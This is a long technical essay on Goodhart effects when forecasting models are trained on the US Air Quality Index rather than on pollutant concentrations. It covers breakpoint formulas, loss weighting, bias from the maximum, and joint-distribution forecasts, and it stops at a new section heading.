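# Training a model on an index instead of the physical quantity it summarises: Goodhart effects in air quality forecasting and beyond

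## What an index is and where it enters training

An index is a number calculated from one or more measured quantities by a fixed formula. Public agencies calculate an air quality index from the concentrations of several pollutants, so that people can quickly judge how clean the air is. The United States version, the Air Quality Index (AQI), runs from 0 for clean air to above 300 for hazardous air. The concentrations it uses are the amounts of each pollutant in the air, measured in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m3) or parts per million (ppm). Many different sets of concentrations give the same AQI, so a machine-learning model can predict the index correctly and still get the concentrations wrong.

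Suppose that monitors in a city record 0.078 ppm of ozone and 8.0 µg/m3 of PM2.5, the fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across that make up much of smoke and haze. The ozone level puts the day's AQI at 126, in the category "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups". A model had forecast 0.040 ppm of ozone and 45.6 µg/m3 of PM2.5, which also gives an AQI of 126. The forecast index is exactly right, but the ozone forecast is about half the true value and the PM2.5 forecast is nearly six times the true value. A resident who only wanted the colour on the map would be unaffected, but a city official who restricted wood burning based on the forecast would be acting against the wrong pollutant.

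This made-up, one-day example shows that the formula allows this kind of error, but not how often real models make it.

### The US formula

The AQI covers ozone, PM2.5, the coarser particles known as PM10, carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines the calculation in *Appendix G to Part 58* of the Code of Federal Regulations.

An agency begins with an average concentration for each pollutant. For particles this is the mean from midnight to midnight. For ozone it is the highest of 17 overlapping eight-hour averages between 7:00 and 23:00, according to AirNow-Tech's *AQI Calculations Overview*, a help page for users of EPA's air quality data. The agency takes the highest value among all the monitors in its reporting area and truncates it, which means cutting off the surplus decimals without rounding: PM2.5 keeps one decimal place,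 ozone in ppm keeps three. It then finds the two breakpoints on either side of the value. A breakpoint is a concentration at which the formula changes slope and category. Between breakpoints the index follows a straight line:

I = (I_hi − I_lo) / (C_hi − C_lo) × (C − C_lo) + I_lo

C is the truncated concentration, C_lo and C_hi are the breakpoints below and above it, and I_lo and I_hi are the index values that belong to those breakpoints. The agency rounds the result to the nearest whole number. This is the sub-index, the AQI value for one pollutant alone. The reported AQI is the largest sub-index:

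AQI = max(I_ozone, I_PM2.5, I_PM10, I_CO, I_SO2, I_NO2)

The pollutant with the highest sub-index is the dominant pollutant (the regulation has "main" pollutant), and it alone sets the reported number.

The table below lists the breakpoints for the two pollutants in the example. The last column shows the PM2.5 values that applied before May 6, 2024.

| Category | Index | Ozone, 8-hour (ppm) | PM2.5, 24-hour (µg/m3) | PM2.5 before May 2024 |
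|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–50 | 0.000–0.054 | 0–9.0 | 0–12.0 |
| Moderate | 51–100 | 0.055–0.070 | 9.1–35.4 | 12.1–35.4 |
| Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 101–150 | 0.071–0.085 | 35.5–55.4 | 35.5–55.4 |
| Unhealthy | 151–200 | 0.086–0.105 | 55.5–125.4 | 55.5–150.4 |
| Very Unhealthy | 201–300 | 0.106–0.200 | 125.5–225.4 | 150.5–250.4 |
| Hazardous | 301 and above | (1-hour ozone only) | 225.5 and above | 250.5 and above |

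The forecast of 45.6 µg/m3 falls between 35.5 and 55.4, so its sub-index is

(150 − 101) / (55.4 − 35.5) × (45.6 − 35.5) + 101 = 125.9, which rounds to 126.

The ozone reading of 0.078 ppm comes from the worked example in EPA's May 2024 guidance. One term in that example has a misplaced decimal point, which Ali (2026) pointed out to the agency in *Correction in of Technical Assistance Document (EPA-454/B-24-002)*. The corrected calculation is (150 − 101) / (0.085 − 0.071) × (0.078 − 0.071) + 101 = 125.5, which again rounds to an index of 126.

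Truncation closes the small gaps in the table. A mean of 9.08 µg/m3, which lies between the end of Good and the start of Moderate, is truncated to 9.0, which gives an AQI of 50. The scale has no upper limit. The regulation assigns an AQI of 500 to 325.4 µg/m3 of PM2.5, and agencies extend the same line to higher concentrations.

Rounding and truncation lose very little information. A PM2.5 sub-index of 126 can come only from truncated values between 45.5 and 45.8 µg/m3, so anyone with the table can recover the concentration almost exactly. Taking the maximum of the sub-indices loses far more. If ozone is dominant and the AQI is 126, the truncated PM2.5 value could be anywhere from near zero to 45.8 µg/m3. The AQI also takes a maximum over monitors and, for ozone, over the hours of the day, so it doesn't show where or when the air was bad.

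A required report must include the index value, the dominant pollutant and, when the index is above 100, the groups of people sensitive to that pollutant. The other sub-indices and the concentrations are optional. A data set built from the required minimum therefore holds only one number and one pollutant's name for each day.

### Breakpoints that move

EPA chose the breakpoints based on law and health research, and it can revise them. An index of 100 usually marks the short-term legal limit for a pollutant. For PM2.5, an index of 50 marks the annual limit, so when EPA lowered that limit from 12.0 to 9.0 µg/m3 in 2024, it lowered the top of the Good category to match. According to EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024), the breakpoints at 35.4 and 55.4 µg/m3 stayed the same because the 24-hour limit did, and EPA lowered the upper breakpoints because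 of newer health evidence.

The same air can thus have two index values. A day with 10.0 µg/m3 of PM2.5 scored 42 under the old table and scores 53 under the new one. A day with 140 µg/m3 went from 195 to 215, and from Unhealthy to Very Unhealthy. A model trained on published AQI values from before and after May 6, 2024 is therefore trained on two different formulas. The concentrations have no such break, and they make it easy to recompute the older index values with the new table.

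The 2024 index table was nearly withdrawn. In November 2025 EPA, under a new administration, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rule that contained it. EPA's *Respondents’ Motion for Vacatur* (2025) argued that this would bring back the 2020 rule and its limit of 12.0. The old breakpoints would probably have returned too. The court refused on June 26, 2026, according to The Climate Litigation Database's *Kentucky v. EPA*. Business groups and 25 states then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule That’s Restricting* (2026). Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reports that the limit of 9.0 was still in place on November 17. EPA also reissued its handbook for agencies, AirNow's *Technical Assistance Document for the Reporting of Daily Air Quality*,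 in May 2026, but the regulation sets the binding numbers. A copy of the regulation checked for updates on September 10, 2026 has the 2024 breakpoints unchanged.

### Maximum or sum

Australia, China and India also build their indices by taking the worst sub-index. Canada does something else. Its Air Quality Health Index (AQHI) adds up estimated risks from three pollutants, each averaged over three hours. Stieb, Burnett and colleagues published the method in 2008, with weights that they estimated from the relation between daily pollution and deaths in Canadian cities:

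AQHI = (1000 / 10.4) × [(e^(0.000871 × NO2) − 1) + (e^(0.000537 × O3) − 1) + (e^(0.000487 × PM2.5) − 1)]

Nitrogen dioxide (NO2) and ozone (O3) are in parts per billion, PM2.5 is in µg/m3, and the factor in front scales the sum so that most values lie between 1 and 10. Each bracketed term is the estimated fractional increase in deaths from one pollutant. The exponents are so small that each term is nearly proportional to the pollutant's concentration. Sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide were initially considered but left out because they added little to the prediction of health effects.

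The table below shows both formulas applied to four days. For simplicity, it uses the same concentrations for every averaging period and holds nitrogen dioxide at 10 parts per billion.

| Day | Ozone (ppm) | PM2.5 (µg/m3) | AQI | AQHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observed day | 0.078 | 8.0 | 126 | 5 |
| The mistaken forecast | 0.040 | 45.6 | 126 | 5 |
| The observed ozone, many more particles | 0.078 | 45.0 | 126 | 7 |
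| Less ozone, more particles | 0.070 | 35.4 | 100 | 6 |

Like the AQI's maximum, the AQHI's weighted sum fails to distinguish the two days in the opening case, scoring both 5. More particles can offset less ozone in the sum, so any two mixtures with the same total get the same score. The AQHI does respond to every pollutant, however. When particles are added to the ozone in the third row, it rises from 5 to 7, from moderate to high risk. The AQI does not change, because it uses only the highest pollutant score and PM2.5 alone would score only 124.

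In the last row, the AQI is 26 points better than on the observed day, but the AQHI is worse. They disagree because the AQI compares each pollutant with its own breakpoints while the AQHI estimates combined risk, not because either formula contains a mistake. A designer who picks one of them therefore also decides which changes in the air count as progress. Some authorities mix the two approaches. Alberta usually uses the national sum but overrides it with a high-risk value when any of several pollutants passes a provincial threshold, such as 80 µg/m3 of PM2.5 in an hour.

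### Four points of entry

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit recorded examples. The loss is the number that training reduces, usually a sum of prediction errors. The gradient is the set of slopes of the loss with respect to the parameters, and a training program uses it to move each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A reward is a number that a program receives after it acts, and training with rewards aims to increase their total. An index can enter training at four points, with a different effect at each.

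A developer can make the AQI the training target, the variable whose recorded values the model learns to predict. The model might take in the weather forecast and the past week's readings and return tomorrow's AQI, with the loss being the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values, summed over days. It does not predict ozone or PM2.5 separately, and nobody can extract a PM2.5 forecast from it afterwards. Converting pollutant concentrations to the AQI discards information before training starts. An ozone day and a smoke day that both score 126 carry the same label, although sunlight drives ozone formation and combustion produces smoke, so the model has to learn two mechanisms from labels that do not distinguish them.

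Another design has the model predict concentrations and puts the formula inside the loss. If g stands for the AQI formula, ĉ for the predicted concentrations and c for the measured ones, the loss for one day is

L = (g(ĉ) − g(c))²

For the opening forecast, the loss is (126 − 126)² = 0. The gradient is also zero, so training does not correct the error. (In practice, a developer has to drop truncation and rounding from g, since they make it a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere.) When the loss is not zero, the correction goes to the dominant pollutant in the prediction and depends on the slope of its segment, which for PM2.5 ranges from about 5.6 index points per µg/m3 in the Good range to 0.7 in the Unhealthy range. This arrangement is probably the easiest one to misread, because a user will naturally take the outputs labelled "ozone" and "PM2.5" for forecasts of those pollutants,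 but training has only tested the index the formula calculates from them together.

A developer can also leave the index out of the loss and use it as the selection metric, the score for choosing among trained models or deciding when to stop training. Suppose one candidate forecasts 0.075 ppm of ozone and 8.5 µg/m3 of PM2.5 for the observed day. Both forecasts are close, and they give an AQI of 115. That is an error of 11 points, so this candidate ranks below the one that gets the pollutants wrong but has an AQI error of zero. Such flukes should mostly cancel over a full year, and choosing among twenty candidates optimises the index much less strongly than many thousands of gradient steps would. Selection on the index is therefore the mildest of the four, at least when every candidate was trained on concentrations.

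Finally, the index can be the reward for an agent, a program that chooses actions. For example, a controller that restricts traffic or runs industrial filters might receive a higher reward the lower the AQI. On the observed day, it would gain nothing by removing particles, because ozone is dominant. It would gain 26 points by reaching the conditions in the last row of the table above, even though PM2.5 has more than quadrupled there. Since the formula takes the highest reading in the area, the controller would gain only by improving the air at whichever monitor is worst. This use of the index affects the air people breathe, while the other three can at most produce a bad prediction.

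### Goodhart's law

This kind of problem is called a Goodhart effect, after Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s the Bank hoped to control the growth of the money supply using statistical relations that had held in past data, but the relations broke down. Goodhart concluded in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

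The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". School test scores were among his examples. His claim goes further than Goodhart's, since it implies that the schooling deteriorates along with the indicator. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, from a 1997 article on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is the easiest to remember but the least exact, because it doesn't specify what the measure was good for or why it stops being good. Later work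 has separated several mechanisms that the slogan doesn't distinguish.

In machine learning, the goal is what the designer or user wants to be accurate or good, and the proxy is the measurable stand-in that the designer optimises instead. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once someone optimises it. Whether the AQI is a proxy depends on the user. For a phone app that shows a coloured dot, the AQI is the goal and a model that predicts it well is sufficient, but a hospital that expects different patients on ozone days and smoke days can use it only as a proxy.

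All three authors were writing about control, but a forecast controls nothing. If nobody acts on a model's prediction of tomorrow's AQI, the prediction does not affect the air. The index is calculated from the concentrations, and training cannot change that calculation. Training could still weaken a regularity among models. Among the models people ordinarily build, those with low error in AQI presumably also have low errors in ozone and PM2.5, because a model usually gets the index right by predicting the concentrations correctly. A search that rewards only AQI accuracy may find models for which this no longer holds. The damage is confined to the forecast, and anyone who has kept the measured concentrations can detect it by comparing them with the forecast.

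When a policy targets the AQI, the relationship at risk is the real-world association between the AQI and health. On ordinary days, a lower AQI goes with healthier air. But a policy of lowering the AQI favours whatever measures do so most cheaply, and the association was never observed under those conditions. Past data therefore cannot reveal the failure in advance, and current AQI readings will look like success. The AQI is also further removed from the goal of a policy than from that of a forecasting model, because a policy exists to protect health, and pollutant concentrations are themselves only a proxy for that.

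The two are not perfectly separate, because a forecast of bad air can change emissions by leading a city to declare an "action day" and ask residents to leave their cars at home. If the model predicted the wrong dominant pollutant, it may have prompted the wrong request.

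## How an AQI loss changes pollutant predictions

We can work out from the breakpoint table which pollutant errors an AQI loss leaves out and which it magnifies. As in the previous section, the loss is the squared AQI error, (g(ĉ) − g(c))², where ĉ and c are the predicted and measured concentrations. The AQI formula g again omits truncation and rounding, and it joins neighbouring bands with a short straight line. Ozone is in parts per billion (ppb), which are thousandths of a ppm.

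All the figures come from applying the published breakpoints to invented days, not from experiments. They show the direction in which the loss pushes a model's predictions, but only measurements can show how much the predictions of real models shift.

### Errors in clean air count most

Inside one category the formula is a straight line with some slope s, so the AQI error is s times the concentration error, and

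(g(ĉ) − g(c))² = s² × (ĉ − c)²

Squared AQI error is therefore ordinary squared concentration error with a weight of s², and the weight changes at every breakpoint.

| Category | PM2.5 slope (points per µg/m3) | PM2.5 weight | Ozone slope (points per ppb) | Ozone weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.56 | 30.9 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Moderate | 1.86 | 3.5 | 3.27 | 10.7 |
| Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 2.46 | 6.1 | 3.50 | 12.3 |
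| Unhealthy | 0.70 | 0.49 | 2.58 | 6.7 |
| Very Unhealthy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| Hazardous | 1.99 | 4.0 | (1-hour ozone only) | |

An error of 1 µg/m3 of PM2.5 adds 30.9 to the loss on a Good day and 0.49 on an Unhealthy day, a ratio of about 63. An error of 7.9 µg/m3 on an Unhealthy day therefore adds about as much to the loss as an error of 1 µg/m3 on a Good day. If a site has 300 Good days and 5 Unhealthy days a year, the Good days outweigh the Unhealthy ones by 60 to 1 in a loss on concentrations and by nearly 3,800 to 1 in a loss on the AQI. For ozone, by contrast, errors count least in clean air and most between 71 and 85 ppb.

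The weights don't always matter. A model that is flexible enough to fit clean and smoky days separately, with plenty of examples of both, can shrink both errors. The weights matter when one adjustment has to serve both kinds of day. Suppose a developer has a single number left to tune, a constant added to every PM2.5 prediction. On clean days the model predicts 4 µg/m3 when the truth is 5, and on equally many smoky days it predicts 80 when the truth is 100. Squared concentration error is lowest with a constant of 10.5, halfway between the two corrections needed. Squared AQI error is lowest at

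(30.9 × 1 + 0.49 × 20) / (30.9 + 0.49) = 1.3

so the smoky-day forecast hardly moves, from 80 to 81.3. The loss on concentrations isn't neutral either. It raises the clean-day forecast from 4 to 14.5, nearly three times the truth, because the largest absolute errors dominate it. Every loss implies some view of which errors matter. With the AQI, that view comes from a table that EPA drew up for another purpose.

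EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024) explains how the agency chose the PM2.5 breakpoints that are not legal limits. The agency set the breakpoint for an AQI of 150 in proportion to the one for 100. It set the breakpoint for 200 at 125 µg/m3, near the bottom of the range in which healthy young adults showed respiratory or cardiovascular effects after two or three hours of exposure. The older upper breakpoints lay on a straight line towards the breakpoint for 500, which EPA's *Proposed Revisions to Air Quality Index and Appendix G for PM2.5* (2023) traces to studies of deaths in the London fog of 1952. Those studies had no PM2.5 measurements. None of these choices makes the number of index points per microgram proportional to the harm per microgram. The index rises steeply in the Good band, where 50 points cover only 9 µg/m3, even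 though EPA considers that air good for everyone.

Some indices also have a ceiling. India's stops at 500, and Guttikunda (2021), in *10 Frequently Asked Questions on Air Quality Index*, points out that PM2.5 concentrations of 500, 1,000 and 3,000 µg/m3 all get the same index value. Above the ceiling the index's slope is zero, so a model trained on it gets no correction for predicting 3,000 µg/m3 when the true concentration is 1,000. The US formula has no such ceiling.

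### The maximum corrects the wrong pollutant

Suppose the true sub-indices for a day are 120 for PM2.5 (43.2 µg/m3) and 60 for ozone (57.8 ppb). The AQI is the larger of the two, 120. If a model predicts PM2.5 correctly, its loss is zero for any ozone prediction from 0 to 76.4 ppb, the level at which the ozone sub-index is also 120. Its loss is also zero if it swaps the two sub-indices and predicts 13.9 µg/m3 of PM2.5 and 76.4 ppb of ozone. Training on more data would not penalise the swap, because swapping the sub-indices on every day would leave each day's AQI unchanged.

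The gradient makes this worse. For pollutant i, the slope of the loss is

∂L/∂ĉ_i = 2 × (g(ĉ) − g(c)) × s_i

if pollutant i has the highest *predicted* sub-index, and zero otherwise. Here s_i is the slope of that pollutant's band at the predicted concentration. The measured air enters only through g(c), which is a single number, so training adjusts whichever pollutant the model predicts highest, even when a different one was highest in the air.

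Suppose that on the same day the model initially predicts PM2.5 too low, at 30.0 µg/m3 (sub-index 90), and ozone too high, at 68.5 ppb (sub-index 95). The forecast AQI is the higher sub-index, 95, which is 25 points too low. The gradient therefore acts only on the ozone prediction and raises it, even though it is already too high.

| | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 (µg/m3) | 43.2 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
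| Ozone (ppb) | 57.8 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| AQI | 120 | 95 | 120 |
| Squared AQI error | | 625 | 0 |

The AQI loss falls from 625 to zero, but the ozone error grows from 10.7 to 18.7 ppb. The PM2.5 prediction, which caused the AQI shortfall, does not change.

A real model uses the same parameters every day, which limits the damage. On days when ozone has the highest sub-index in both the observations and the prediction, training moves the ozone prediction towards the observed value, and the improvement carries over to other days. A pollutant that is almost never dominant gets little of this correction, so the damage depends heavily on how often the same pollutant dominates at real sites. If a pollutant is never dominant, the labels show only that its sub-index was no higher than the AQI.

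If an archive names the dominant pollutant along with the AQI, the developer can partly fix the problem by comparing that pollutant's predicted sub-index with the AQI and penalising the other pollutants only when their predicted sub-indices exceed it. This treats the other sub-indices as censored observations, meaning values known only to lie below some limit. It prevents the swap and applies the correction to the right pollutant. In the example, training would raise PM2.5 to 43.2 µg/m3 but leave ozone at 68.5 ppb, still 10.7 ppb too high, because its sub-index of 95 does not exceed the AQI.

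Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, give a more extreme case. One policy would leave five pollutants with sub-indices of 25, 25, 301, 25 and 25, and another would leave all five at 300. The AQI ranks the first policy as worse by one point. A model that forecast one outcome when the other occurred would have a squared AQI error of 1, which is less than the loss from a 1 µg/m3 error on a clean day.

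Changing how the formula combines the pollutants only partly helps. Roberts and colleagues describe a revised index, which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2004, that multiplies the maximum sub-index by two factors, one based on the average sub-index and one on how evenly the pollution is spread. It can distinguish five sub-indices of 100 from a single 100 with four 10s, since their averages are 100 and 28. Guttikunda describes an index that averages the two worst pollutants. On the example day it would be 90, and both pollutants would receive a correction during training. But, as with Canada's sum, it can't distinguish some mixtures, so any prediction whose two highest sub-indices add up to 180 would have zero loss.

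### Converting an index forecast back to a concentration

Even with one pollutant and no maximum, the bends in the formula cause a bias. Suppose that tomorrow's PM2.5 will be either 3 or 15 µg/m3 with equal chance, perhaps because nobody knows whether the wind will turn. The corresponding AQI values are 16.7 and 62.0. If the model forecasts an AQI of a, its expected squared error is

½ (a − 16.7)² + ½ (a − 62.0)²

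Suppose PM2.5 is equally likely to be 3 or 15 µg/m3, which correspond to AQIs of 16.7 and 62.0. The expected squared error in AQI is lowest when the model predicts their mean, 39.3. That converts back to 39.3 / 5.56 = 7.1 µg/m3, but the mean concentration is 9 µg/m3. If the model instead predicts a concentration and the loss function converts it to AQI, the loss is still lowest when the model's PM2.5 output is 7.1 µg/m3.

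More data or a larger model would not remove this bias, because 7.1 is the forecast that minimises that loss. The bias could matter in practice, because a year of such days averages 9.0 µg/m3, exactly the US annual limit, while the converted forecasts put the average well below it.

In general, training on squared AQI error leads to a predicted concentration of g⁻¹(E[g(C)]), where C is the uncertain concentration, g is the formula that converts a concentration to an AQI, g⁻¹ converts it back, and E is the average over the possible values of C. By Jensen's inequality, this prediction is below the true average concentration where g gets flatter as pollution rises, and above it where g gets steeper. The next table shows the effect for several pairs of equally likely values.

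| Pollutant | Possible values | Mean AQI | Converted back | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 (µg/m3) | 3 or 15 | 39 | 7.1 | 9 |
| PM2.5 (µg/m3) | 25 or 45 | 103 | 36.1 | 35 |
| PM2.5 (µg/m3) | 45 or 105 | 155 | 61.3 | 75 |
| PM2.5 (µg/m3) | 100 or 300 | 316 | 232.9 | 200 |
| Ozone (ppb) | 40 or 70 | 69 | 60.4 | 55 |

The bias changes direction from band to band, so no single factor can correct it. In fairly clean air, the model underpredicts PM2.5 and overpredicts ozone.

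A developer can avoid this bias by training on absolute error instead of squared error. The best forecast is then the median, and the median concentration converts to the median sub-index. If PM2.5 is equally likely to be above or below 8 µg/m3, the sub-index is equally likely to be above or below the value for 8 µg/m3. Absolute error in the index still counts an error of 1 µg/m3 in clean air 7.9 times as heavily as one in the Unhealthy band. It also doesn't solve the problem for several pollutants, because the median of a maximum is generally not the maximum of the medians.

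### Categories and moving breakpoints

A model can also be trained to predict only the AQI category. The Unhealthy band for PM2.5 runs from 55.5 to 125.4 µg/m3, and every value in it has the same label. A forecast of 56 therefore counts as correct when the measured concentration is 125, but a forecast of 55.4 counts as wrong when the measured concentration is 55.5.

The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the category that occurred, so it ignores how the classifier divided the rest among the other categories. If the day turns out Unhealthy, a forecast of 60% Unhealthy and 40% Very Unhealthy has the same loss, 0.51, as a forecast of 60% Unhealthy and 40% Good. The predicted probabilities still contain some information about the concentration near the edges of a band, but very little in the middle of a wide one. This is because weather that typically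 brings 56 µg/m3 will sometimes bring a day in the category below, while weather that typically brings 90 µg/m3 rarely will.

Revising the AQI breakpoints also causes errors. The 2024 revision moved a day with 140 µg/m3 of PM2.5 from an AQI of 195 to 215, so a model that had learned the old table perfectly would have a squared error of 400 on that day. If the training data contain equally many such days from before and after the change, and the date isn't an input to the model, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is 205. That converts to 129.5 µg/m3 under the new table and 154.5 under the old one, so it is wrong under both. EPA expected the new upper breakpoints to move some days into a worse category mainly during events such as wildfires, and the training data contain the fewest examples of those days.

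The revision also raised the weight of a PM2.5 error below 9 µg/m3 by 78%, because the first 50 index points now span 9 µg/m3 instead of 12. A developer who retrains on relabelled data therefore also changes how much clean days count relative to smoky ones, probably without intending to.

### Which averages of AQI values make sense

A squared-error loss adds up AQI differences from different days and different pollutants, and an accuracy score averages them. Measurement theory studies which uses of a scale's numbers are legitimate, including whether such sums mean anything. Roberts and colleagues call a statement meaningful if no permissible change of scale can turn it from true to false or back. "Today is twice as hot as yesterday" is not meaningful in this sense, because 80 °F is twice 40 °F but the same temperatures are 26.7 °C and 4.4 °C. "This box is twice as heavy as that one" is meaningful,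 because the only permissible change is the unit of weight, which preserves the ratio. On an ordinal scale, such as a ranking of minerals by hardness, any change that keeps the order is permissible, so comparing medians is meaningful but comparing means is not.

The paper finds that AQI values can be compared, averaged and even divided, because the AQI is the same whether air is measured in cubic feet or cubic metres. A statement such as "the average AQI fell" is therefore true or false regardless of the unit. In the Kaoping region of Taiwan, for example, the annual average fell from 68.5 to 62.0 between 1997 and 2001. The paper also requires a statement to be useful for some decision, and percentage changes in the AQI fail this requirement because the same percentage can describe different changes in air quality. A doubling from 50 to 100 takes the air from Good to Moderate, while a doubling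 from 100 to 200 takes it from Moderate to Unhealthy.

Their first verdict seems too generous. It lets the unit of volume change but keeps the breakpoints fixed, and the breakpoints are a convention that EPA has changed. Take two towns with two days of PM2.5 readings each:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 on the two days (µg/m3) | 12 and 12 | 3 and 31 |
| Mean PM2.5 (µg/m3) | 12 | 17 |
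| Mean AQI, old breakpoints | 50 | 52 |
| Mean AQI, new breakpoints | 56 | 54 |

Town B had the worse average AQI under the old table, and Town A has the worse average under the new one. For a single pollutant, the order of individual days never changes, so medians over an odd number of days rank the towns the same way under both tables. With several pollutants, the order of days can change too. A day with 49 ppb of ozone has an AQI of 45 under both tables, but the AQI of a day with 10.0 µg/m3 of PM2.5 rose from 42 to 53, making it the worse of the two days.

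Equal sub-indices for different pollutants mark only roughly the same point relative to health effects, because EPA sets the value of 50 in different ways. It uses the annual limit for PM2.5, half the short-term limit for carbon monoxide, and health evidence directly for ozone. This is another weakness of comparisons between pollutants, which Roberts and colleagues defend on the ground that equal sub-indices mark the same point.

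It is safer to average concentrations and convert to AQI afterwards, if at all. IQAir ranks countries this way, by mean PM2.5 weighted by each city's population. Roberts and colleagues consider the ranking useful, although they note that Chad's place as the worst country in 2022 rests on a single monitor. They consider a yearly average of AQI values useless for ranking countries. An average error of 5 AQI points is also a poor measure of a forecasting model's PM2.5 accuracy, because it could mean an error of 0.9 µg/m3 on Good days or 7.1 µg/m3 on Unhealthy ones.

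### When the AQI is what the user needs

Training on the AQI still makes sense if the goal is to forecast the AQI, which is what many people need. According to Guttikunda, scientists and industry need concentrations, regulators need both concentrations and an index, and parents, journalists and campaign groups are better served by an index. US health advice depends on the AQI category, and EPA publishes AQI forecasts to help people plan the next day's outdoor activities. A PM2.5 forecast that is right on average doesn't help someone decide whether to go running if the AQI forecast is wrong.

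The uneven weights suit this user because they convert pollutant errors into the AQI points that the user reads. An ozone prediction anywhere between 0 and 76 ppb does no harm if PM2.5 still sets the AQI. A model trained to predict concentrations suits this user less well, because its loss also penalises errors that don't change the AQI.

A plug-in forecast is the index value calculated from a single predicted concentration of each pollutant. On the day when the concentration is equally likely to be 3 or 15 µg/m3, a model trained on concentrations correctly predicts the mean, 9, which the formula converts to an AQI of 50. The direct forecast is the expected AQI, 39.3. Its expected squared error is 514, while the plug-in forecast's is 627, about 22% more.

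The maximum adds a bias of its own, which is always upwards or zero. Suppose that the sub-indices for ozone and PM2.5, X and Y, are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 80 and standard deviation 20. The plug-in forecast is max(80, 80) = 80. To find the expected AQI, write the maximum as

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The first part averages 80. The difference X − Y has mean zero and standard deviation 20 × √2 = 28.3, so its average absolute value is 28.3 × √(2/π) = 22.6. Half of that is 11.3, so the expected AQI is 91.3. The plug-in forecast is 11 points too low even though both pollutant forecasts are right on average. Its expected squared error is 400, compared with 273 for a forecast of 91.3.

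This happens because the AQI rises if either pollutant turns out worse than expected, but doesn't fall if only one turns out better. This also affects alerts. Each sub-index has a 16% chance of exceeding 100, but the chance that at least one does is 29%, which a plug-in forecast of 80 doesn't show.

The size of the bias depends on how the pollutants vary together. With a correlation of ρ between the sub-indices, the expected maximum is 80 + 20 × √((1 − ρ)/π). A correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 88.0, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 93.8. The bias nearly disappears when one sub-index is much higher than the other. With means of 120 and 60 and the same spread, independent sub-indices have an expected maximum of 120.2, only 0.2 above the higher mean. The case for training on the index is therefore strongest where the two highest sub-indices are often close, or where forecasts are very uncertain.

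A model trained directly on the AQI doesn't have to estimate the spread or the correlation, because the recorded AQI values already reflect both. It can also be trained on archives that contain only the index. But whenever the breakpoints change, the developer has to relabel the data and retrain the model, which requires the original concentrations.

### Forecasting the pollutants together

The two aims conflict as long as the forecast is a single set of concentrations. On the day with 3 or 15 µg/m3, a prediction of 9 matches the mean PM2.5 but gives the wrong expected AQI, while a prediction of 7.1 gives the right expected AQI but the wrong mean. Adding the two losses would produce a prediction between 7.1 and 9, which is wrong for both purposes.

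A forecast of the joint distribution avoids the conflict. In place of one value per pollutant, the model produces many possible versions of tomorrow, each with a concentration for every pollutant, so that together they represent how likely the various combinations are. The developer passes each version through the AQI formula separately and averages afterwards. Here is an example with four equally likely versions, using the official truncation and rounding:

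| Version | PM2.5 (µg/m3) | Ozone (ppb) | AQI | Dominant pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 48 | 44 | Ozone |
| 2 | 12 | 78 | 126 | Ozone |
| 3 | 44 | 42 | 122 | PM2.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 64 | 80 | Ozone |
| Mean | 20 | 58 | 93 | |

The plug-in forecast from the mean concentrations is an AQI of 71, with PM2.5 dominant. The four versions give an expected AQI of 93 and an even chance of exceeding 100, with ozone dominant in three of the four. The mean concentrations remain available. If EPA changes the breakpoints, the developer can replace the table and recompute the AQI from the same versions without retraining the model.

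The distribution has to be joint because separate forecasts for each pollutant, however good, don't specify which values occur together. Pairing the same four PM2.5 values with the same four ozone values from highest to lowest (44 with 78, 18 with 64, 12 with 42 and 6 with 48) changes the AQI values to 126, 80, 56 and 44. The expected AQI drops from 93 to 77 and the chance of exceeding 100 drops from one half to one quarter, although neither pollutant's own forecast has changed.

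This also accounts for most of the difficulty. Six pollutants have 15 pairwise correlations, which may well differ between a hot, still week and a windy one. The AQI also takes a maximum over monitors and, for ozone, over 17 eight-hour windows, so a city with ten ozone monitors needs 170 related ozone values in each version of tomorrow. A distribution of city-wide averages would understate the maximum. Estimating the chance of a rare event takes many versions, since even with 100 of them, an estimate of a 5% chance has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The model also needs measured concentrations for training, so archives that contain only the AQI can't be used.

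A joint forecast can also make errors that a direct AQI model avoids. If the model in the earlier example estimated a standard deviation of 10 when the true value is 20, it would forecast an expected AQI of 85.6 instead of 91.3, removing only half of the plug-in bias. A direct model would learn 91.3 from the recorded AQI values without estimating the spread. A developer has to test which model forecasts the AQI better at a given site, using proper scoring rules on days kept out of training. Someone who needs only the AQI and has years of labels calculated from one AQI breakpoint table may reasonably decide that the joint forecast isn't worth the effort.

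## When optimising a proxy lowers the goal

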